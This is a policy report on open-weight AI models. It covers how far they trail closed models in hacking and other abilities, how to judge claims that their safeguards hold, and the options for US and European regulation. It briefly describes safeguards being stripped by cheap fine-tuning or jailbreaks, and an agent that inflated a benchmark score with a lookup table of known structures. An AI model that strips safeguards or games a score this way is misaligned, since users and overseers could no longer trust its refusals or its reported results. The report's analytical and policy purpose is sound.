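| Unnamed molecule designer | 100.7% | $12.73 |
| ProteinMPNN | 109.5% | $19.22 |
| RFdiffusion3 | No clear success | $31.24 |

An agent could score above 100% without building a better tool by optimising for the one measure used for scoring. On RFdiffusion3, one agent appeared to match the original but had mostly returned known protein structures from a lookup table. RFdiffusion3's own published training code also scored zero within the 12-hour limit, so the limit may explain some of the failures.

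The agents may also have succeeded by remembering the public tools' code from their training. An automated check found clear or possible signs of this in 17 of the 24 ProteinMPNN attempts, compared with only 3 of 24 for the closed tool, whose code was never public. However, the score for the closed tool was easy to achieve, and all four agents came close to 100% with just the abstract.

Withholding weights therefore protects a small, specialised tool less than its developer might expect. If the method is public and the data is available, an outsider may be able to rebuild some of the tool's functions for the price of a meal. Refusals by the coding agent may not prevent this. Claude Fable 5 declined the task, but the open-weight Kimi K3 reached 97.7% on its best ProteinMPNN attempt. The experiment has little bearing on leading general-purpose models, which cost far more to train. It also started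 with the training data in place, so, like the protein study, it strengthens the case for controlling dangerous data. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, warn that agents could help people modify or build harmful biological tools, and argue that biosecurity efforts need to adapt.

### How to judge a claim that an open model is safeguarded

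1. **Establish what the testers ran.** They may have used the bare weights, the weights with added filters, or the developer's online service. A result for the online service does not apply to a downloaded copy.

2. **List the attacks.** Direct requests are the weakest test, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed. Public jailbreaks are better, and attacks designed for the particular model are better still. The list should include harmful tasks with an innocent wording. If the developer filtered the training data, testers should also supply the missing information in the prompt, alone and together with further training.

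3. **Check whether the testers trained the model further.** If they did not, the claim covers prompting only. If they did, the report should state what kind of data they used and how much ability came back. The best comparison is with an unfiltered version of the same model, which usually only the developer has. Without one, testers can still report what the retrained model is able to do.

4. **Compare the budget with an attacker's.** "Resisted 500 training steps" sounds impressive until one learns that 10,000 steps on a 6.9-billion-parameter model cost about $50. The report should give the computing cost, the skill required and the difficulty of getting the data, and say whether the attack was still making progress when the testers stopped.

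5. **Credit the hosted version separately.** A host can add filters, ban users and repair a weakness, but only for people who use its service. It may also add very little. According to the design company ZURB, the nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 through its API and found that it refused none of the hacking or biology tasks. CAISI did not test Z.ai's service and warned that results there might differ from its own.

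6. **Limit the claim to what the tests covered.** CAISI's evidence supports saying that an unmodified copy of GLM-5.2 refuses most openly malicious hacking requests. To claim that the model is safe from misuse by hackers, a tester would have to remove the refusals and show that what remained was not dangerous.

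## Measuring how far open-weight models trail closed ones

Because users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, the risk it poses depends mainly on what it can do. Closed models have usually reached each new level of ability first, which gives governments some warning. NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the delay between leading closed models gaining a capability and open-weight models gaining it. If the runway is six months long, a government that finds a dangerous ability in a closed model has about six months to prepare before anyone can download a model with the same ability.

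NTIA wanted the government to encourage audits of closed models that are ahead of the best open ones, and to require those audits where it has the authority. Because nobody can undo a release of weights, restrictions work best if they come before an open-weight model has the ability they are meant to address. NTIA also recommended tracking what open models persistently fail to do.

Defenders can use the time before open-weight models catch up to find vulnerabilities. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its closed model Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai launched the open-weight GLM-5.3 in August. In Anthropic's tests it built working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, according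 to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but NIST also found a small gap, placing GLM-5.3 only about four months behind the leading American systems in hacking.

Four months is long enough to find many software flaws, but protecting users from them can take longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's findings, describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 studied security fixes that were public but had not yet reached Firefox users. The model turned these fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

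### How CAISI turns scores into months

CAISI's method is based on item response theory. It uses the same equation as the simple mixed model in NIST's statistical report, with an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each benchmark task.

1. CAISI records which tasks each model solves. Its chart for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, used 35 models and 16 benchmarks, with the same agent software and token limits for every model.
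2. It assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability *p* = σ(θ − δ). Here σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability.
3. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. Every domain, such as mathematics or hacking, has equal weight, and so does every benchmark within a domain.
4. CAISI converts the abilities into points. An extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by 10, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. One unit of θ is worth about 174 points. The zero of the scale is arbitrary, so only differences between models have a meaning.
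5. It plots the points against release dates and draws a trend line for each country through the models that beat all their predecessors. The gap is how much earlier American models had reached the Chinese model's score.

CAISI scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. The 460-point difference corresponds to an odds ratio of 10^(460/400), or about 14. If V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, so GPT-5.5 solves it about 93% of the time. On a task that V4 solves 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 succeeds about 99% of the time. The same difference in ability therefore produces a gap of 43 percentage points on the first task and 9 on the second, so an easy benchmark can make two unequal models look similar.

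V4 scored about the same as GPT-5, which was about eight months older. The American frontier had therefore moved roughly 460 points in eight months, or nearly 60 a month. The 95% margin of error on V4's score was 28 points, equal to only about half a month of progress at that pace. This margin accounts for chance but not for the choice of benchmarks, which can change the estimated lag by much more.

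The conversion also depends on how fast the frontier advances. If it advanced twice as fast, a model 460 points behind would be only four months behind, although it would be no closer in ability. The gap in months may therefore shrink because closed models are improving faster, not because open models are catching up.

CAISI compares countries, while NTIA's runway compares closed models with open ones. The two comparisons have given similar results because the best American models are closed and the best Chinese models have mostly been open-weight. The results would diverge if a leading Chinese developer stopped publishing its weights.

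### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months or eight

CAISI (2026) published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May. It used nine benchmarks in five domains:

| Domain | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 81% | 79% | 73% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 44% | 78% | 60% | 41% |
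| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 96% | 91% | 87% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 46% | 79% | 63% | – |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 100% | 92% | 90% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 96% | 95% | 93% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 99% | 94% | 92% |
| **Overall points** | | 800 ± 28 | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 |

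CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 difficult hacking puzzles, and CAISI estimated V4's score from only some of them. SWE-Bench Verified tests whether a model can repair faults in real software. PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are not public either, although a few outside parties may have seen them. GPT-5.4 mini has no ARC-AGI-2 score because of technical problems with the run.

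V4 was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested. It beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics benchmarks. But it was 14 to 17 points behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, and those gaps are most of the reason its overall score was low.

According to DeepSeek's own technical report, V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI put the gap at eight months. Both sets of scores may well be accurate, because DeepSeek's report did not include the three benchmarks where V4 did worst. DeepSeek could not have included PortBench because it has no access to it.

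Outsiders cannot inspect the private tasks behind CAISI's figure, so a flaw in PortBench could count against V4 without anyone outside CAISI noticing. But keeping tasks private also protects against training on the answers, and V4 was almost as far behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. Some outside evidence also suggests weakness in abstract reasoning. A commenter in the online discussion *How far behind are open models* points out that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2026, did worse on ARC-AGI-2 than Grok 4, an American model from July 2025.

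CAISI also has a national interest in the answer. When it published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, the commerce secretary announced that "American AI dominates". CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks for V4 before seeing the results. This would prevent it from dropping tests on which V4 did well, but it could still have started with tests that suit American models, and by 2026 it already knew a good deal about where DeepSeek's models were weak.

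The weighting raises a similar problem. Abstract reasoning counted as much as all of mathematics, although V4's only abstract reasoning score came from ARC-AGI-2. Weighting each domain equally is a reasonable default, but another evaluator could just as reasonably have chosen weights that gave V4 a smaller gap.

CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond to show that it had set V4 up correctly. This is good evidence that the model was working properly on short questions, but weaker evidence that it was on PortBench and the hacking puzzles, where a model acts over many steps and its score also depends on the surrounding software and the token budget.

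The evidence that V4 was more than two months behind is strong, because British tests of hacking ability also found a larger gap. The eight-month figure is less certain.

#### What V4 costs to run

CAISI also compared costs. It first excluded American models that did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. It then compared what the two models cost to run on tasks that both had solved. V4 was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks compared, and its costs ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. CAISI left out ARC-AGI-2 because of the failed run, and PortBench because its cost method cannot yet handle partial scores.

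The cost comparison depends heavily on the reference model. In September 2025, CAISI found that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model at similar performance. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared DeepSeek V4 with Opus 4.5, which scored similarly on AISI's hacking tasks. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 cost $0.28.

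CAISI's comparison is more useful to a business looking for the cheapest model that is good enough, while AISI's is more useful for judging how much an attacker could save by switching to an open model.

### GLM-5.2 and the British estimate

CAISI's next estimate of the gap was smaller. In July 2026, it assessed GLM-5.2 and found the model similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in hacking ability to Opus 4.6, which was four months older. CAISI called GLM-5.2 "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release.

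As with V4, the results were uneven. GLM-5.2 scored between 95% and 99% on the three mathematics benchmarks, and the leading closed models scored at most a few points higher. It solved 39% of the CTF-Archive-Diamond puzzles, compared with 70.5% for GPT-5.5, and scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 80% for Mythos Preview. CAISI tried to be fair to the model by using a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests. Scores were 5–10% lower without it.

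CAISI changed its tests between May and July, so its results don't show that open models gained two months on closed ones in that time. The GLM-5.2 assessment left out abstract reasoning, one of V4's weakest areas, and added ExploitBench, the set of tasks in attacking the Chrome browser. CAISI reported scores for both models on eight benchmarks, and GLM-5.2 led V4 by more than about two points on only one of them, CTF-Archive-Diamond, where it led by seven. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore come from the new selection of tests.

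AISI's study, also from July, covered only hacking. It found that GLM-5.2 and V4 trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months in internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

The study used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from puzzles for a technically minded beginner to problems for an expert with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, and V4 did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

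The other was a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model has to attack from start to finish. The attack in this range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. On average it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4 did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best model of its time at hacking. V4 was therefore more than seven months behind on this range, so the headline estimate of four to seven months slightly understates its lag.

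AISI considers the range weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. A model may also stall on a range because it cannot keep to a long plan, even if it has the hacking skills for the next step. But a real attack on a company is more like the range than a set of short tasks, so the larger gap may be more relevant. AISI's ranges lack active defenders, which makes them easier to attack than a well-protected network.

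The narrowing since 2025 is plausible but hard to check because AISI did not publish the earlier results. AISI has also reported that closed models' hacking ability is growing at an increasing rate, which could by itself reduce the gap as measured in months.

AISI also warned that its result does not predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had produced some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. A gap in months covers only abilities that open models have already reached.

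### The joint test of Kimi K3

The British and American institutes jointly tested the next leading open model, Kimi K3. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, made it available through its own service on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. The institutes published their results on 23 July, so this time the public had a government assessment before the weights were due.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The assessment does not give the gap in months. CAISI had earlier measured 40.7% for GPT-5.5, which is about three months older than Kimi K3, so Kimi K3 was probably more than three months behind on this benchmark.

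The most dangerous result in ExploitBench is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The strongest models achieved it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average, and Kimi K3 never did. Nobody could yet say how many months Kimi K3 trailed them in this ability, because it had not caught up.

In "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. An average can hide a success like this, which matters because someone attacking a weakly defended company may need to succeed only once and can run the model again if it fails.

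The institutes called the assessment preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they ran only some of their usual tests. They estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, so the estimate had a wider margin of error than those for other models. GLM-5.2 also scored 24%, higher than the 21.4% CAISI had published for it the same month, so a difference of two or three points on this benchmark means little.

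### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI (2026), a private research group, used an index combining many benchmarks to estimate in May that the best open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. In October, the group published Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which estimated that GLM-5.3 had the hacking ability that the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

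The researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated how long open models released since May 2024 trailed closed ones, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026). For each open model, he took the day its weights became public and looked back for a public closed model that had already scored at least as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model at the start of December, came out 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. Most of the other gaps were between two and six months.

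Mozilla, the maker of Firefox and an advocate of open models, estimated a gap of 4.4 months between open and closed models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla compared the length of the tasks each can complete.

| Source | Date (2026) | What it covers | Open models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May | Overall ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
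| Epoch AI | May | Overall ability | Best since January | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July | Overall ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September | Length of tasks | Best open models | 4.4 months |
| NIST, in The Straits Times | September | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
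| Barry | October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, in HeadTopics | December | Overall ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |

#### Subject and choice of tests

The gap between open and closed models varies by subject, and estimates differ on where it is smallest. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than overall. Epoch AI's figures suggest a wider gap in hacking than overall, although they describe different models. Epoch AI also found a gap of about seven months in a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. An overall figure is therefore a poor substitute for testing the particular danger a government is worried about.

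The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests within a subject. Anthropic found GLM-5.3 almost level with Mythos at building working attacks on software vulnerabilities. But GLM-5.3 succeeded at least once in only three of the 13 longer attack scenarios that the security company Irregular gave it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. Like AISI's findings for GLM-5.2, these results suggest that open models are further behind on long attacks than on single steps.

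Developers publish tests that show their models at their best. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. On ExploitBench, however, Kimi K3 scored 32%, below the 38% that CAISI had measured for Opus 4.8.

Independent public indices can also make the gap look small. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave V4 52 points and GPT-5.5 60 in *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), the day before CAISI published its estimate of eight months. The company also sometimes changes the tests in its index, which makes scores from different years hard to compare, so Raschka used one fixed version of a related index. The two indices placed Kimi K3.1 Pro differently. Willison (2026) reported that it scored 55 on the company's current index, two points above Fable 5.1, while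 Raschka's fixed index put it 64 days behind Fable 5.1.

Epoch AI and CAISI seem to have disagreed less about how good open models were than about how long ago closed models had been that good. Epoch AI wrote in May that the average difference between open and closed models was about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI had found almost exactly the same difference for V4, which it placed level with GPT-5 when GPT-5.5 was the leader. Yet Epoch AI's average gap was four months and CAISI's was eight.

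#### Computing budget

The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes tests by Lyptus Research that put open models 5.7 months behind closed ones in hacking. When the researchers raised the token limit from two million to ten million, GPT-5.3 Codex went from completing tasks that take humans 3.1 hours to completing ones that take 10.5. If open models benefit less from extra tokens, a test with a low limit will understate the gap.

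To check for this, AISI repeated its short tasks with 50 million tokens each, 20 times the original limit, and the open models still matched the same closed ones. Its estimate of the gap may even be slightly too large, because AISI did not look for the settings at which the open models perform best.

Comparing models at equal token limits also leaves out price. A full run of "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4. An attacker with $85 could run V4 about 70 times. Repeated runs would help with steps that V4 completes occasionally, but not with steps it can never complete.

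#### Release dates and hardware

The measured gap also depends on which dates are compared. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. On 3 December it was still the best open model, and Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days before that date. Both figures are correct. The first is how long governments had to prepare before that level of ability became openly available, and the second is how old the best freely available technology was on that date. For GLM-5.3, counting from October instead of August would add about two months, which is most of the difference between NIST's figure and Epoch AI's.

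Developers often offer a model through their own service before they publish the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro. For NTIA's purpose, the right date to use is when the weights are published, because the developer controls the model until then.

Few people can run the largest models, even after the weights are public. Mozilla's suggested setup for Kimi K3 uses at least 64 specialised chips. The best open model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top of the index Mozilla used, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. A criminal would therefore have to wait longer than any figure in the table to run an equivalent model at home, but this delay does not protect against a foreign government or anyone who can rent a data centre.

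#### Unreleased models

Most of these estimates start from the day a closed model became public, but CAISI and AISI test some models before release. If an institute sees a new ability a month before launch, its government has a month longer to prepare than the published gap suggests.

Limited releases, such as that of Mythos Preview, further complicate the comparison. Excluding Mythos because ordinary customers could not use it makes the measured gap between GLM-5.3 and the closed frontier smaller, but including it better shows how much warning governments and defenders had.

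Open-weight developers have unreleased models too. Z.ai held GLM-5.3 back for two weeks of extra safety testing, which gave governments slightly more time to prepare. Governments usually learn about such a model only when it launches, so they cannot be sure how much time they have left, though they can measure afterwards how much they had.

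## Deciding whether to restrict, monitor or promote open weights

A government can use an estimate of the gap between closed and open models to judge roughly how long it has before a dangerous ability becomes freely available, but it still has to decide whether to restrict, monitor or promote open weights. NTIA's July 2024 report is the most detailed public answer to that question from an American agency. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden had told the Commerce Department to consult the public about open weights, and NTIA received 332 comments. NTIA concluded that the evidence was not enough to justify restrictions or to rule them out in the future.

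NTIA also described a procedure for deciding later. It said the government should work out which risks openness adds, watch indicators of those risks, and consider acting when an indicator crosses a set threshold. The main doubts are whether a government can do this quickly enough, and whether the American government has really tried.

### Which risks count

NTIA considered only marginal risk, the risk that open weights add to what closed models and other technologies already pose. A risk had to meet three conditions:

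1. It is greater with open-weight models than with similar closed ones. If both write equally convincing scam emails, the emails do not count against openness.
2. It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, or from AI models too small to meet the order's definition.
3. It comes from future models, over and above those whose weights are already public, because nobody can take those back.

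NTIA applied the same conditions to benefits, and commenters generally agreed with the approach. The approach stops a government from treating open models more harshly than equally risky alternatives.

In 2024 NTIA could not tell whether hacking met these conditions. Free attack tools already existed, many hackers might not bother to switch from them, and models seemed likely to help most with phishing in the near term. The evidence that hacking meets the conditions is much stronger now. GLM-5.3 has turned public security fixes into working attacks on Firefox for about $1,000 each, which a search engine cannot do. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, the closest closed equivalent to GLM-5.3. By contrast, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, estimated that anyone could strip GLM-5.3's safeguards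 for a few thousand dollars in computing.

Hacking therefore meets the first two conditions fairly clearly. The comparison with earlier open models is harder to pass, and gets harder with each open release. Now that GLM-5.3 is public, restricting an equally capable successor would do very little to limit attackers.

The committee also described a series of break-ins at large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to the public reports it cited, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The break-ins are evidence of real harm, but to judge the marginal risk, investigators would need to know whether the attacker could have done the same with a closed model or ordinary tools.

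### NTIA's three options

NTIA's first option was to restrict open weights, for instance by banning the publication of some weights, imposing export controls or requiring staged release. Supporters argued that this would make it harder for malicious people to adapt a model, especially one trained on biological data. It could also slow rival states. The *Geopolitical Considerations* chapter of NTIA's report warns that some countries could use American models to improve their military and intelligence capabilities.

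But restrictions would hinder outside research on safety and bias, and might push talent and investment abroad. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have found for open-source software. A badly drawn rule could also miss harmful models. The executive order's definition, for example, did not cover the models people use to make AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, which have well below 10 billion parameters.

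Monitoring, the second option, would give the government time to hire experts and to aim any later measures at a specific risk, while the public kept the benefits of open models. Its drawbacks are cost, the burden on small companies, and the danger that compulsory disclosure would expose trade secrets. NTIA acknowledged that poor monitoring could spend public money without reducing the risks much.

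The last option was to accept openness or promote it through subsidies, government purchasing or favourable regulation. This would place the least burden on developers and help small businesses and academics, who have lost ground to private companies in AI research. However, NTIA thought this approach would leave the government less able to understand or prepare for new risks, and that subsidies could make some of those risks worse.

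NTIA recommended that the government monitor open weights, promote them to some extent, and keep the power to restrict them if needed. The government would first collect evidence through audits, research and testing. It would then compare the evidence with thresholds, and consider intervening once the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits. The intervention could target something other than the weights. For example, if a model helps people build a dangerous object, controlling the materials may work better.

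NTIA recommended that the government set criteria for which models to test before their weights became public, and that it publish the test results where possible. This recommendation looks especially important in hindsight. NTIA also admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively.

### Filling in the monitoring template

An appendix to the report shows how monitoring could lead to a decision. Experts name a risk, choose indicators for it, set a threshold for each indicator and list possible responses.

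NTIA gives the example of a person who uses AI to make a weapon. It considers two indicators, each with four levels. The first is how much training the person needs, from a doctorate down to the knowledge of an average adult. The second is where they can get the materials, from a heavily regulated supplier to a local shop. A grid combines these levels into 16 situations. Restricting models is a possible response in 11 of them and the only response in two, where the materials are already heavily regulated and the person is an average adult or a hobbyist. In three situations, all involving people with advanced degrees and regulated materials, NTIA's example response is to do nothing.

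NTIA did not fill in the template for hacking. The table below does so with evidence from 2026.

| Part of the template | Entry for cyberattack | Evidence from 2026 | Defined by a government in public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Open models let more people break into important systems | Break-ins at South Korean banks | Yes, in broad terms |
| Indicator: skill | The least training a person needs to succeed with the model's help | AISI grades tasks by difficulty, but tests models working without people | **No** |
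| Indicator: independence | How often the model completes a long attack alone | Kimi K3 completed a 32-step simulated attack in one of ten attempts | The test, yes; a dangerous score, **no** |
| Indicator: cost | The price of a working attack | About $1,000 for each Firefox release | **No** |
| Indicator: warning time | How far open models trail closed ones | Four to seven months in July | The measure, yes; a minimum, **no** |
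| Threshold | The level at which the government considers acting | A classified American threshold, for closed models only | **No** |
| Response | Warn and patch, limit hosting, or restrict weights | Early access to closed models for defenders | Some measures exist; **none** has a public trigger |

Governments have made good progress on measurement, but they have not said publicly which result would make them act. A rule for when to act could be simple. For example, a government might decide that a model is dangerous if it completes the 32-step attack in at least half of its attempts. The two best closed models in the July tests would have met this threshold, with six and seven successes in ten attempts, but Kimi K3 would not. The government would then know to warn operators of important networks and ask for early access to the next open models. One half is only an illustration, and experts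 might well choose a lower threshold because an attacker can try repeatedly.

Some secrecy about thresholds is reasonable, because a detailed list of dangerous abilities could help attackers or allow developers to train a model to score just below a threshold. But people outside government cannot tell when officials have ignored a threshold for open models unless they know it exists.

### Whether risk can rise by small steps

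NTIA's comparison with models already released can miss risk that builds up over many releases. Suppose an amateur using the best open model has a 2% chance of breaking into a typical company, and each new release adds three percentage points. Evaluators could fairly call each increase small, but after ten releases the chance would be 32%.

NTIA wrote that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not by itself make it wise to release an unsafe open model, and that this comparison matters mainly when the proposed response is to restrict weights. The template also uses fixed levels, so if an average adult can make a weapon with a model's help, the indicator is at its highest level even if the latest increase in capability was small.

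NTIA's test for intervention requires marginal risks to outweigh marginal benefits, but NTIA did not say what date to measure them from. Measuring how many months open models trail closed ones does not solve this problem, because closed models also keep improving. Open models could stay four months behind for years while becoming far more dangerous.

A government should compare a new model with those already available when deciding whether to restrict its weights. If a Chinese model is already public, banning an equally capable American one harms legitimate users and does little to hinder criminals. When deciding whether the total risk calls for action of some kind, the government should compare the new model with what was available on a fixed date, such as July 2024. This second comparison might justify spending more on cyber defence even when the first gives no reason to restrict the model.

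### Whether the evidence comes too late

NTIA also acknowledged that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after a release has made the restriction useless. Its solution was the policymaking runway, which treats closed models as an early warning of what open models may later be able to do.

This partly worked in 2026. The limited release of Mythos Preview in April gave about four months' warning before Z.ai launched GLM-5.3. But the American government spent half that time, from June to the start of August, writing a voluntary review that did not cover open models. It had no procedure ready for restricting GLM-5.3, even if it had wanted to.

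Governments therefore have to set thresholds and decide on responses before a closed model raises serious concern. Open models trail closed ones by only a few months, which is not enough time to choose an indicator, debate the threshold and pass a law.

Critics disagree about what to do with uncertain evidence. In a statement Anthropic published in late July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that testing before release should determine whether an open model adds risk. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter, favours protections based on "real and demonstrated harms". That is a good standard for products a company can recall, but a poor one for open weights. If demonstrating a harm means waiting for an attack, the protection would start after the attacker had downloaded the model.

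The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that government restrictions currently threaten innovation and liberty more than open models threaten security. The argument has some merit, because a mistaken ban also harms people, and they are harder to identify than the victims of a cyberattack. But it is much weaker as an objection to testing a few very capable models before release than as an objection to early bans.

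### What the United States did next

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. NTIA's advice still stood, but developers no longer had to give the government safety reports, a source of the evidence NTIA wanted to collect.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 moved towards promoting open weights. It described open models as valuable for innovation, academic research and American influence abroad, and left developers to decide whether to publish weights. The government was to create a supportive environment, partly by improving access to computing power. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, linked open models to sovereignty, privacy and customisation at an international meeting that year, according to the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year*.

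The plan also gave NTIA the new task of bringing businesses and others together to encourage small and medium-sized companies to adopt open models. This is compatible in principle with NTIA's earlier advice, which recommended monitoring open models and some promotion of them, but the plan did not ask NTIA to build the system of indicators and thresholds.

Congress may push the Commerce Department to do more to promote open models. In September 2026 a House subcommittee approved the Open-Source AI Leadership Act. Rep. Gabe Evans (2026), its sponsor, said it would direct the department to support the use of American open models, partly by identifying barriers to adoption.

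Some of the monitoring NTIA proposed exists. CAISI tests open models, measures how far they trail closed ones and publishes many of the results. But no US agency appears to have published a portfolio of risks with thresholds and responses, which was the core of NTIA's proposal.

Policy on open models nearly changed more sharply in the summer of 2026. In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that both the American and Chinese governments had signalled plans to restrict open models. The White House preferred banning particular Chinese models to banning all of them, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, which drew on New York Times reporting. The industry letter followed on 24 July. *Responsibility follows control*, a post on software developer Dries Buytaert's blog, dri.es, counted more than 230 signatories.

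On 4 August officials told companies that the new review framework would not cover open models. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that the exemption included Chinese models. Axios reported that the framework states it should not be read as a restriction on open models after their release. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete" within 48 hours of going through the process.

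Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) pointed out that the exclusion covers the models that worry Washington most, those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model voluntarily. A review that Chinese developers could ignore would have limited value, but an American developer planning to publish a powerful model has no clear way to get it tested through this review first. NTIA recommended this kind of testing in 2024.

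The exclusion may be temporary. Officials told the industry that they were considering adding open models to the framework, according to the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). Xinhua (2026), the Chinese state news agency, reported that exempt models might face review if their abilities advanced sharply, but nobody has said publicly how large an advance that would take.

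The US government has restricted its own use of Chinese models. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* describes an order, made public in October, that bans DeepSeek from the systems of federal civilian agencies. In November the two House committees recommended extending the ban to all Chinese models in federal systems and contract work. These restrictions could protect the government from flawed or manipulated software, but they don't stop criminals from using the same models to attack it.

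### The European exemption and the British position

The EU AI Act exempts developers of general-purpose models from two duties under Article 53 if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. These developers do not have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or give documentation to companies that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

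The exemption ends if the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, whether or not the weights are public. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also deny the exemption to models whose licences restrict commercial use or require large users to buy a separate licence. The House committees found that some Chinese developers' newer licences require certain large customers to negotiate separate agreements, so these developers might lose the exemption.

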